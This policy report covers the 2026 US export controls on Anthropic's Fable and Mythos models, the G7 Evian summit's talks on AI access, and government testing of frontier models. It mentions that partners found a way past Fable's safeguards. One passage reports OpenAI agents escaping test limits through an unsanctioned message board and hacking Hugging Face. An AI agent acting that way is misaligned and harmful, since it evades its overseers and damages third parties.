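The government's authority looks strongest over the foreign employees who handle Anthropic's weights directly, though they have the least part in the dispute. Its authority is arguable over answers that would help a foreign user carry out a cyberattack, and it looks weak over a teacher in Toronto who asks Fable to improve a lesson plan. The government could defend a ban on her only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters were too poor to distinguish her from an attacker.

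Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the federal government in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable's outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

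The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for. It is unclear whether the suit is still active. A judge could well find that there is nothing left to decide, and the government would then keep a power that no court had examined in this dispute.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. He said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. A member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House first. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was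 CAISI's job.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides showed that it could bypass Fable's safeguards. Officials considered the problem serious and asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it. Sacks says Anthropic refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls. If this is accurate, the company had a chance to avoid the order.

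Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It argued that the reported method led only to minor results that other public models could produce without any trick, and that applying the same standard for recalls to everyone would stop all new releases by frontier labs. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match the reported results.

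Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But it reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A group of cybersecurity experts also urged the government to reverse the order.

Anthropic accepted government control in principle. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its response to the order, Anthropic again accepted a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

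Part of this disagreement is about what a control should prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two approaches. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if it would add substantially to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, it restricts any model with a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good defence under the first approach but irrelevant under the second.

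Hoefer thinks critics underrate the case for the broader approach. Nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of added danger may act too late. Judging added danger also takes detailed, current knowledge of every rival model, which officials may not have. But almost every frontier model has some capability that a cautious official could call dangerous. To follow the broader approach consistently, the US government would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 as well, which it reportedly had no plans to do.

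The argument about irreversible harm is also weaker for a hosted model than for published weights, because the company can close access again at any time. It can't take back the answers the model has already given, which is a fair reason for a brief pause while experts check a worrying report. It is harder to see why the pause had to begin with a secret letter that omitted the findings Anthropic needed to respond.

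Some critics suspected that the administration issued the export order because of a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. They were still in court over this in June, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. R Street, a free-market think tank, accused the administration of applying export controls selectively to a firm it disliked. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a grudge, since it suggests officials were worried about the strongest models in general. But that worry doesn't explain why officials made a request to OpenAI before its launch and imposed a ban on Anthropic after its launch.

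### Where the government relied on the companies

The case shows that the US government can close an American lab's hosted model to foreigners within hours and with little procedure. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, even for a single foreign customer. Kessler testified that nobody held such a review before the letter to Anthropic, which shut out all foreign customers, and that none was required.

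The government still depended on companies for much of what happened, including the warning, which came from Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found the way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models. Those ties give Amazon the expertise and access to find such problems, but also commercial interests in what the government does about them. Federal testers had examined the same safeguards before the launch and missed this method, which isn't damning, since outsiders regularly find flaws that official testers overlook. But the government evidently can't rely on its own testing to know when to use its power.

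Lutnick had barred only foreigners, but Anthropic had no record of its users' citizenship and turned the models off for everyone, so even an American hospital lost Fable. R Street notes that a person could register for an account without stating a nationality and could disguise their location with cheap software. An American user could also pass answers on to anyone abroad. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic, by making the harm from the order obvious. That is possible, but Anthropic had only 90 minutes to act and few lawful alternatives.

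Export controls have long covered software and unpublished technical data, as Hoefer points out, so R Street goes too far in claiming that they can only work where there are physical chokepoints. The government lacked a way to tell which users the ban applied to. This helps explain why Mythos came back before Fable, even though Mythos was less guarded. Officials could list Mythos's few institutional users, but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had made Fable available.

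The government also needed Anthropic to repair the safeguard. CAISI could test the new filter, but only the company could train it and build it into the service. As long as both sides wanted Fable back, each needed the other. The government would have needed much less help from Anthropic if it had ordered the model closed permanently.

Other governments had neither the legal power to stop the order nor a technical way around it. AISI had helped test Fable before launch, yet Chatham House notes that restricting foreign access also shut out safety institutes and cyber defenders in allied countries. When the United States began making exceptions, it chose American organisations first. Countries that rely on a hosted American model therefore have to consider what both the lab and Washington might do. "Trusted partners" became a topic at the G7 summit while the ban was still in force.

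### Has the United States begun licensing models?

Officials completed the voluntary framework around 1 August, as the June order required, but have not published it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it (Fortune, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a legal campaign group, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September to get it. The group also wanted to know which companies take part and what legal authority supports the arrangement (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement over the documents in September, but the administration then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration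 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October officials told the group that they were withholding all 30 records they had found, which run to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the United States now has, in effect, a licensing system for AI models (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he thinks no lab can treat a government request as optional after seeing what happened to Fable. The administration can therefore decide what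 standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, although Congress has passed no law giving it this power.

People with quite different politics agree with him. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, says the June order actually set up an involuntary preapproval system. The White House denies this, and formally it is right. A true licensing law would make it illegal to release a model without permission, whereas a lab can still lawfully release one without consulting anybody unless it has received a letter.

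Kessler's own testimony is the strongest evidence against the denial. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him how the government could make the next lab come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A lab's lawyers would have to take that as a warning. OpenAI had accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic letter, but the timing alone can't show that it did so out of fear.

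"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on labs, but it may suggest a more orderly process than exists. Licensing systems usually have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and some way to appeal. Here a developer cannot look up which test results would lead to a restriction. Some of the tests have to stay secret because publishing them could help attackers. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping those tests classified while publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers would at least know whether the government will review their models. Bills before Congress would require independent audits and security testing of frontier models, or reports to congressional leaders after serious incidents. Kessler told the July hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government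 to write more rules for releasing frontier models.

The secrecy affects foreign governments too. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* whether the framework prevents a lab from sharing a model with them. AISI and similar bodies can test American models only because the labs let them, so a lab's confidential promise to Washington could end that access without a public order like the one in June.

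## What did the laboratories ask for at the Evian summit, and what did the leaders agree?

On 17 June 2026, five days after the US order that closed Fable and Mythos to foreigners, the G7 leaders had lunch at Evian with the heads of twelve AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all asked for US-led international cooperation on AI. Allied governments wanted access to the American models restored, and some assurance that it would last. The leaders issued nine joint texts, none of them about frontier AI. By early December there was still no public scheme for sharing American models.

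### The guests and the closed room

The lunch lasted about 110 minutes, according to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Five of the companies the ministry lists were American or American-owned: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the business software firm Salesforce. The other six G7 countries had one each: Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (United Kingdom). India, a guest at the summit, had Sarvam AI. The list did not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese lab.

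Press counts of the executives vary. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) counts eleven chief executives, while the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) mentions "more than a dozen AI bosses". Twelve is the safest figure, because the Japanese ministry names the companies and The National also reports twelve invitations. Meta sent its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, instead of its chief executive, which may explain the count of eleven.

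*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes the session as the first to include the heads of AI companies. This is consistent with Kirton, who counts it as the second to include company heads of any kind, because the guests at the first, at Deauville, came from internet companies.

France, as host, drew up the guest list. French officials released most of the names on 12 June, the day of the US order, according to Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety*. The G7 Research Group reports that President Emmanuel Macron personally invited Sam Altman of OpenAI. Bitter thinks France deliberately included a company from every member country because members other than the United States saw their dependence on it as a liability. The choice of companies fits that reading, since Synthesia makes AI video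 and Black Forest Labs is known for image models, and neither was an obvious guest for a discussion of models that can hack into banks.

President Trump sat between Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, opposite Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Macron sat between Amodei and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Altman, Amodei and Wang each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president would normally sit. Axios' *New global order* concluded that the leaders had treated the executives as peers. The protocol fits that description, but the executives could have had little influence on the summit's written results, because officials had negotiated the texts over the preceding months and days, and Macron announced all nine texts soon after the lunch.

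Journalists could not attend, so public accounts of the discussion come from attendees or people who spoke for them. OpenAI briefed reporters on Altman's speech. Axios confirmed key remarks by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Politico relied on interviews and readouts from five attendees, and one participant also shared detailed notes. The fullest account of Amodei's proposals comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, and Anthropic declined to comment on it. Altman's position is therefore much better documented than Amodei's.

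### Three proposals from the largest labs

Amodei's proposal was the broadest. He wanted a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relays CNBC's report. One of CNBC's sources said the areas he listed for cooperation included structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and work on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. "Structured access" usually means roughly the same as restricted release, the method used in Project Glasswing. Amodei also told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over the rollout of advanced AI.

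Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with other democracies. He said everyone had been talking about such a body, so he was probably supporting an idea already under discussion. He told the leaders that people would look back on this time as "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the approach to a point at which AI transforms human life.

Altman wanted an international forum that would establish globally accepted standards for testing models, provide expert and impartial analysis of their capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. He also warned the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", and said that no single lab should be making the decisions.

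| | Amodei (Anthropic) | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Altman (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he proposed | A coalition of countries | A standards body | An international forum |
| Who would lead | The United States | The United States, in cooperation with other democracies | The United States, according to OpenAI's Chris Lehane |
| What it would cover | Rules and standards, access to models, trade in chips, security risks | Standards | Testing standards, analysis of risks, cooperation |
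| Place of access to models | One of the areas for cooperation | None in his published remarks | A likely benefit of agreed standards, according to Lehane |
| Evidence | Mostly anonymous sources | Remarks that Axios confirmed | OpenAI's briefing and remarks that Axios confirmed |

The proposals are more alike than they first appear. Altman's forum sounds the most international, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters after the lunch that the United States would lead the process. He also said that creating standards would be a "pathway helping to ensure ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. If so, a government that wanted its hospitals and banks to keep an American model would have a good reason to join an American-led testing system. But Lehane was describing a hope, and did not promise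 that a country following the standards would keep its access.

Altman's warning was about labs, but the other leaders were also worried about the US government, which had cut off their countries' access on 12 June against the wishes of the lab concerned. In the same speech, Altman said that OpenAI was an American company and would be governed by American law, although it deeply appreciated the sovereignty of the other democracies in the room. He was presumably stating a legal fact, but it means that a Canadian minister who followed his advice to refuse to leave decisions to the labs would still have to persuade the US government.

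Amodei asked for American leadership while Anthropic was still negotiating with the Trump administration to get its two models back. Anthropic stood to benefit from a coalition with agreed terms of access, which could bring back its foreign users and make another sudden ban less likely. Kirton wrote the day before the lunch that all the large firms had a reason to want a coordinated approach, because without one they would have to follow eight different sets of rules, one for each G7 country and one for the EU.

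### What the smaller firms wanted

Arthur Mensch of Mistral was the most sceptical of the executives whose views are public. He told Politico that a company or country can become "unassailable" in foreign markets by owning and enforcing standards, and that American firms tend to ask others to trust them to set standards at home and then export them. Mensch had a commercial reason to worry, since Mistral competes with those firms and would lose from a standard written around their products. But his point is sound, because whoever writes a test for frontier models has to decide which dangers to measure and which safeguards count, and the labs with the most advanced models will usually have the most experience of both.

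During the lunch, Mensch talked about supply chains and argued that countries should stay dependent on one another because this would keep the new global economy stable. This argument suits Mistral better than an appeal for generosity would, because France has some of the companies and skills that the Americans need.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the leaders that the G7 should make sure it produces "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable. He was referring to China's position as the only other major AI power. Afterwards he said the participants had discussed several proposals for governing AI, and that "the consensus was we need something". Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia thought standards would probably have the most effect and be the most realistic thing to agree on. He also wanted the G7 and its allies to stay together to win the race against authoritarian countries.

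Uljan Sharka of Domyn took Washington's side in the dispute over Mythos. He said he did not blame Trump for the order, because Anthropic had forced the government to act by advertising its models as highly capable of finding holes in software. The press accounts of the lunch contain no comparable proposals from Meta, Salesforce, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs or Sarvam AI.

### The "trusted partners" plan

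At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, two days before the lunch, representatives of several countries discussed wider access to advanced models with American officials. They spoke mainly to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the letter to Anthropic, according to a diplomat quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A scheme to let "trusted partners" use restricted American models, first reported by the Financial Times, came out of these discussions and was the idea that would have affected access most directly.

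Diplomats at Evian used "trusted partners", a phrase from Trump's executive order of 2 June, in a new sense, to mean foreigners who might get access to US AI models despite the export controls. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that their number would be limited.

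Who could get access would depend on whether the trusted partners were countries or companies. If France were a trusted partner, a French hospital or regulator might get access because it was French. If only companies could qualify, the United States might approve a French bank and refuse the authority that supervises it. Approving companies one at a time would have been closer to existing practice, since Anthropic had selected its Glasswing members that way.

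Nobody published criteria or named a body that would apply them. In practice the US government would have decided, because it had imposed the restriction and only it could grant an exemption. The lab would then have had to open the accounts. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the plan as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure, under which partners would accept conditions of use and oversight that satisfied the United States. It warns that the plan would rank members of the Western camp by how much access each received.

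Supporters of the plan argued that it would help keep the West ahead of China. Diplomats told The National that if Washington did not want China to catch up, it should set up trusted partners to exchange innovations. Better access would also let allied countries find flaws in their own banks and power grids before an attacker did. Neither argument addresses the American concern that more users mean more chances to steal or misuse a capability. A White House official told Reuters only that the president's team had an "open line of communication" with allies and was still dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

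### What the governments wanted

Macron was the most outspoken of the leaders. He called it a "good thing" that American officials now recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction. Asked whether he and others had requested access to Anthropic's models, he said he had strongly urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that he appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be switched off at any moment.

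He may have made that plea outside the lunch. Mensch said the participants had not addressed the suspension "head-on", and Politico found little sign in the discussion that Washington had just cut its allies off. Macron also said that France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. This threat was weakened because France was not close to matching the American models.

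Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, avoided the quarrel. She said at the lunch that it was in the interest of both the EU and the United States for Europeans to use the best models safely. Payne and Brice report that she praised American moves to make AI companies act responsibly and compared testing a model to testing a plane before it flies. According to To Manifesto, she said that the EU already had legal safeguards with similar aims to the new voluntary US checks, and that the EU and the United States together make up 70% of the global market. She also mentioned plans for "gigafactories", large public computing sites for training models, and said Europe was not seeking isolation.

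Von der Leyen's officials were blunter than she was, arguing that measures against serious AI risks should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to Euronews (2026). The EU was lobbying to be treated as a trusted partner, which may be why von der Leyen was so polite. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also hoped for intensive coordination with the American government. He said that all countries should benefit from the new technologies, but admitted that Europe had to catch up.

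Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition of the kind Amodei described, according to two of CNBC's anonymous sources. His office did not immediately respond to CNBC's request for comment. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said frontier AI posed serious risks and that finance, telecommunications and electricity needed protection from cyberattacks. She pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process as a basis for trustworthy AI and said Japan hoped to host an AI summit.

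Trump came with Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told the group about an uncle who had been an engineer at MIT and digressed to the recent ceasefire with Iran, according to people who spoke to Politico. Afterwards he called the meeting "excellent", said AI could be great and bad, and stressed that the United States was ahead of China. He also said the talks with Anthropic were "going fine". He and his officials discussed a US-led effort on standards, according to Axios, but no published account describes any of them offering access to a particular country.

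### What the leaders put in writing

Macron listed the nine adopted statements at his closing press conference, which the G7 Research Group published in English as Macron (2026), *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. The statements cover geopolitical issues, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online. The commitments on AI are in the statements on growth and on minors.

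The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, especially in the financial sector, in coordination with financial supervisors and representatives of global financial institutions and technology companies. The labs can therefore expect to be invited to more of these talks. The leaders also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate", and encouraged their cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other more. The cyber expert group consists of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, so it is a sensible place to discuss how a model like Mythos might threaten a bank, but it has no authority over who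 may use the model.

In a passage on energy and commodities, the same statement calls on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but nothing suggests that the leaders had AI in mind. They also promised to identify weak points in their supplies of critical technologies and to reduce "excessive dependencies", again without mentioning AI models.

In the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), the leaders wrote that science and policy benefit from shared data, "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, and promised to support this research. The end of the sentence limits its purpose to evaluating objectively how the systems affect minors' safety. Bitter quotes it without that ending, as if the leaders had agreed on common standards for AI in general. Tests of whether a chatbot harms minors will not help anyone decide whether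 a foreign power company may use Mythos.

Macron claimed a larger agreement in his speech, saying the leaders had agreed to build a "platform" on which a number of democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information on their effects on security. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. The idea probably had broad support, since Lehane independently described a "coalescing" around a forum. But the only evidence of the platform is Macron's account and the recollections of participants. No adopted text gives it members, powers or a budget, and The Next Web reports that the gathering produced no binding commitments.

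The G7's digital ministers had shown more interest in openness on 29 May, before the American order. Their declaration linked openness with innovation, research collaboration and broader access to AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. This support was general and gave no country a claim on a particular model.

### From June to December

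Macron had predicted progress on access within weeks, and the United States lifted its controls on 30 June. Pressure from the allies may have helped, but there is no public evidence that it did. The first US exemptions had gone only to American organisations, which suggests that the summit had not produced a fast route for trusted partners.

The talks on standards continued in September. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. He had raised AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Carney had said a week earlier that a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, would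 make sense.

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October to follow up on Evian. Only the OECD joined the G7 members for the discussion of frontier AI, and the guest countries attended only the item on protecting young people. The AI discussion resulted in a chair's statement, a summary that France issued as host. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement from the Japanese government's translation.

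The October statement covers much more than the June texts. It lists the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and of unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release, and saw a need to coordinate the sharing of information about risks and incidents. They preferred to use existing bodies and frameworks, such as the international network of government AI testers, the standards organisations and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Developers and independent experts would take part voluntarily.

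France also raised the option of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, which four groups now handle under its digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy work. The ministers did not decide to create one. Such a group would fall short of the platform that Macron had announced in June, though it could grow into it. The statement does not mention access to American models or trusted partners.

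As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a formal trusted-partners scheme. No G7 government has published a list of partners, criteria for joining or an application procedure. A private understanding could exist, since the US government is keeping its framework for new models secret. The nearest public equivalent is still Anthropic's programme for security professionals.

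## How do governments find out what a model can do?

Any scheme for trusted partners would need somebody to decide which models are dangerous enough to restrict, and which safeguards are good enough to lift a restriction. The lab usually learns the facts behind such a decision first. Governments can find out some of them, because Britain and the United States have skilled testers and the EU has a law that lets it demand answers. But governments know much less about a model before its release than afterwards, and they know least about the models a lab keeps for its own staff.

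### What a regulator has to know

A model's capabilities are hard to measure from outside the lab. Anyone can open an account and test a public model, but its filters hide some of what it can do. A tester who tried to find out how well Fable could attack a bank would mostly learn how well its filters work. To measure the underlying skill, testers need a version with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos, which only the lab can supply. Outsiders can test the safeguards more easily, because an ordinary account is often enough to look for ways past them. However, only the lab can see how often its filters miss something in daily use.

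A regulator may also want to know who uses a model and for what. Labs and cloud companies have the account records and logs, which a government can obtain through a contract or a legal demand. Sometimes nobody has the information. When Washington barred foreigners from Fable in June, it found that Anthropic had no record of its users' nationality.

Governments may also not find out about accidents. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements exist for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. This incident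 must have been harder to keep quiet because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If a model misbehaves inside its developer's own network, there may be no outside witness.

Models in internal use are the hardest for governments to learn about. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos for six weeks before the company announced the model in April. A government that only watched for launches would not have known about it during those weeks.

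| What a government needs to know | Who knows it | How a government can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The lab, and testers it admits | Its own tests, which before release mostly need the lab's permission; legal demands in the EU |
| Strength of safeguards | The lab, and outsiders who find a way past them | Its own tests, or tips from other companies |
| Users | The lab and cloud companies, in part | Contract terms, or legal demands for records |
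| Incidents | The lab and any victims | Reporting duties where the law has them; otherwise whatever the lab or a victim chooses to tell |
| Models used only inside the lab | The lab, and evaluators it invites | Mostly by asking |

### The EU's negotiations for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the EU could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so the European Commission had to ask for access. OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models while Anthropic held out, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and staff from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that once its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make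 sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

The Commission acted before August. Its officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about the model's capabilities and request access for the EU, according to people cited in *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (Bloomberg, 2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that no EU agency had been offered the model before. Britain's AISI had already tested it.

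Anthropic and the EU still had to agree on terms, although The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* treated this as the end of the standoff. In Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a source said they needed a framework guaranteeing "secure access" on the European side. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that they were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. This concern is reasonable because an agency that uses a hosted model to look for security flaws in its own network sends details of that network to the company's servers, and Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for a time to check for misuse.

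The US order of 12 June came less than two weeks after the offer. Chatham House says the EU lost its access, but ENISA was still negotiating in early June, so the EU may have lost an offer rather than a working account. By 10 September, Anthropic had granted ENISA access to Mythos 5, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to American organisations.

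ENISA helps European governments defend their networks, while the Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act. Through Glasswing, ENISA can see what Mythos can do to European software, which is useful to anyone writing rules. But ENISA has this access as a customer, on terms that Anthropic can change and the US government can override.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The AI Act gives the Commission a firmer basis for finding out what a model can do. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. The company must also tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and can't do, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

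Developers of the strongest models have further duties because these models may pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

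Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and answers. If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give the evaluators access through an API or by other means, including access to the source code. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses information or access risks the same fines as one that breaks the underlying rules.

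On paper, no other government described here has a clearer right than the EU to inspect an American lab's model. But that right depends on the model being "on the EU market". Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the European public, and Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so the Commission would have had a good argument for inspecting both. It would have a much weaker argument for a version that only American organisations can use, and a weaker one still for a model that never leaves the lab. The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025, though few of those are still near the frontier.

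The Commission seems to have settled the dispute over Mythos without using these powers, although it looked like the obvious first case for them. MLex reported that ENISA got Mythos 5 "following discussions" and did not mention a formal demand. The prospect of a demand may have helped. That would fit the timing of Anthropic's first offer, two months before the powers began, but Anthropic was also about to open Glasswing to many more foreign organisations and may have been ready to include ENISA anyway. The Commission can ask a lab for documents without announcing it, so such uses of the Act would be hard to see from outside.

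The AI Office also needs people who can interpret what it receives. A lab writes its own technical documentation and runs most of the tests described in it. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gives the AI Office technical assistance, which suggests that the Office doesn't have all the expertise it needs in-house.

### Britain's testers and the American queue

Britain has taken nearly the opposite approach. It has strong testers, but they have no legal right to examine models. AISI, which the government set up in 2023, relies on labs to give it access before release. Its staff give a model difficult tasks, for example in hacking, to see how much it could help an attacker, and they try to break its safeguards. They share the results with the lab, which can fix the problems they found. AISI cannot stop the lab from releasing a model.

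This worked fairly well while labs wanted to cooperate. Then, on 9 September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. At first, the company seemed to have made this decision alone.

Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites an American official, who said Washington wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official explained that this was "because they're American companies" and said it had been the policy for every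 new frontier model.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's help in testing Fable's safeguards before its launch in June. Perhaps the US government had already finished its own review of Fable, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested. The security argument is stronger, because a model that can find unknown flaws in operating systems will also find flaws in American government systems, and each additional tester might learn of them before anyone repairs them. It is still odd to apply this argument to Britain, which already shares a good deal of secret intelligence with the United States.

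Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his institute lacked access. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so it isn't clear how far the company was following the White House's wishes rather than its own. Either way, AISI could do nothing about it. The British testers' wait also made any early access less useful, since American organisations were already using the model.

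The White House reportedly changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British government gave the report some indirect support on 3 December, when Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment".

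In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), David Reed MP asked whether ministers had talked to their American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Elmore replied that the two countries talk regularly about AI, but didn't say whether they had discussed the pause. The answer doesn't name any model, so it leaves open whether AISI ever got Mythos 5.1.

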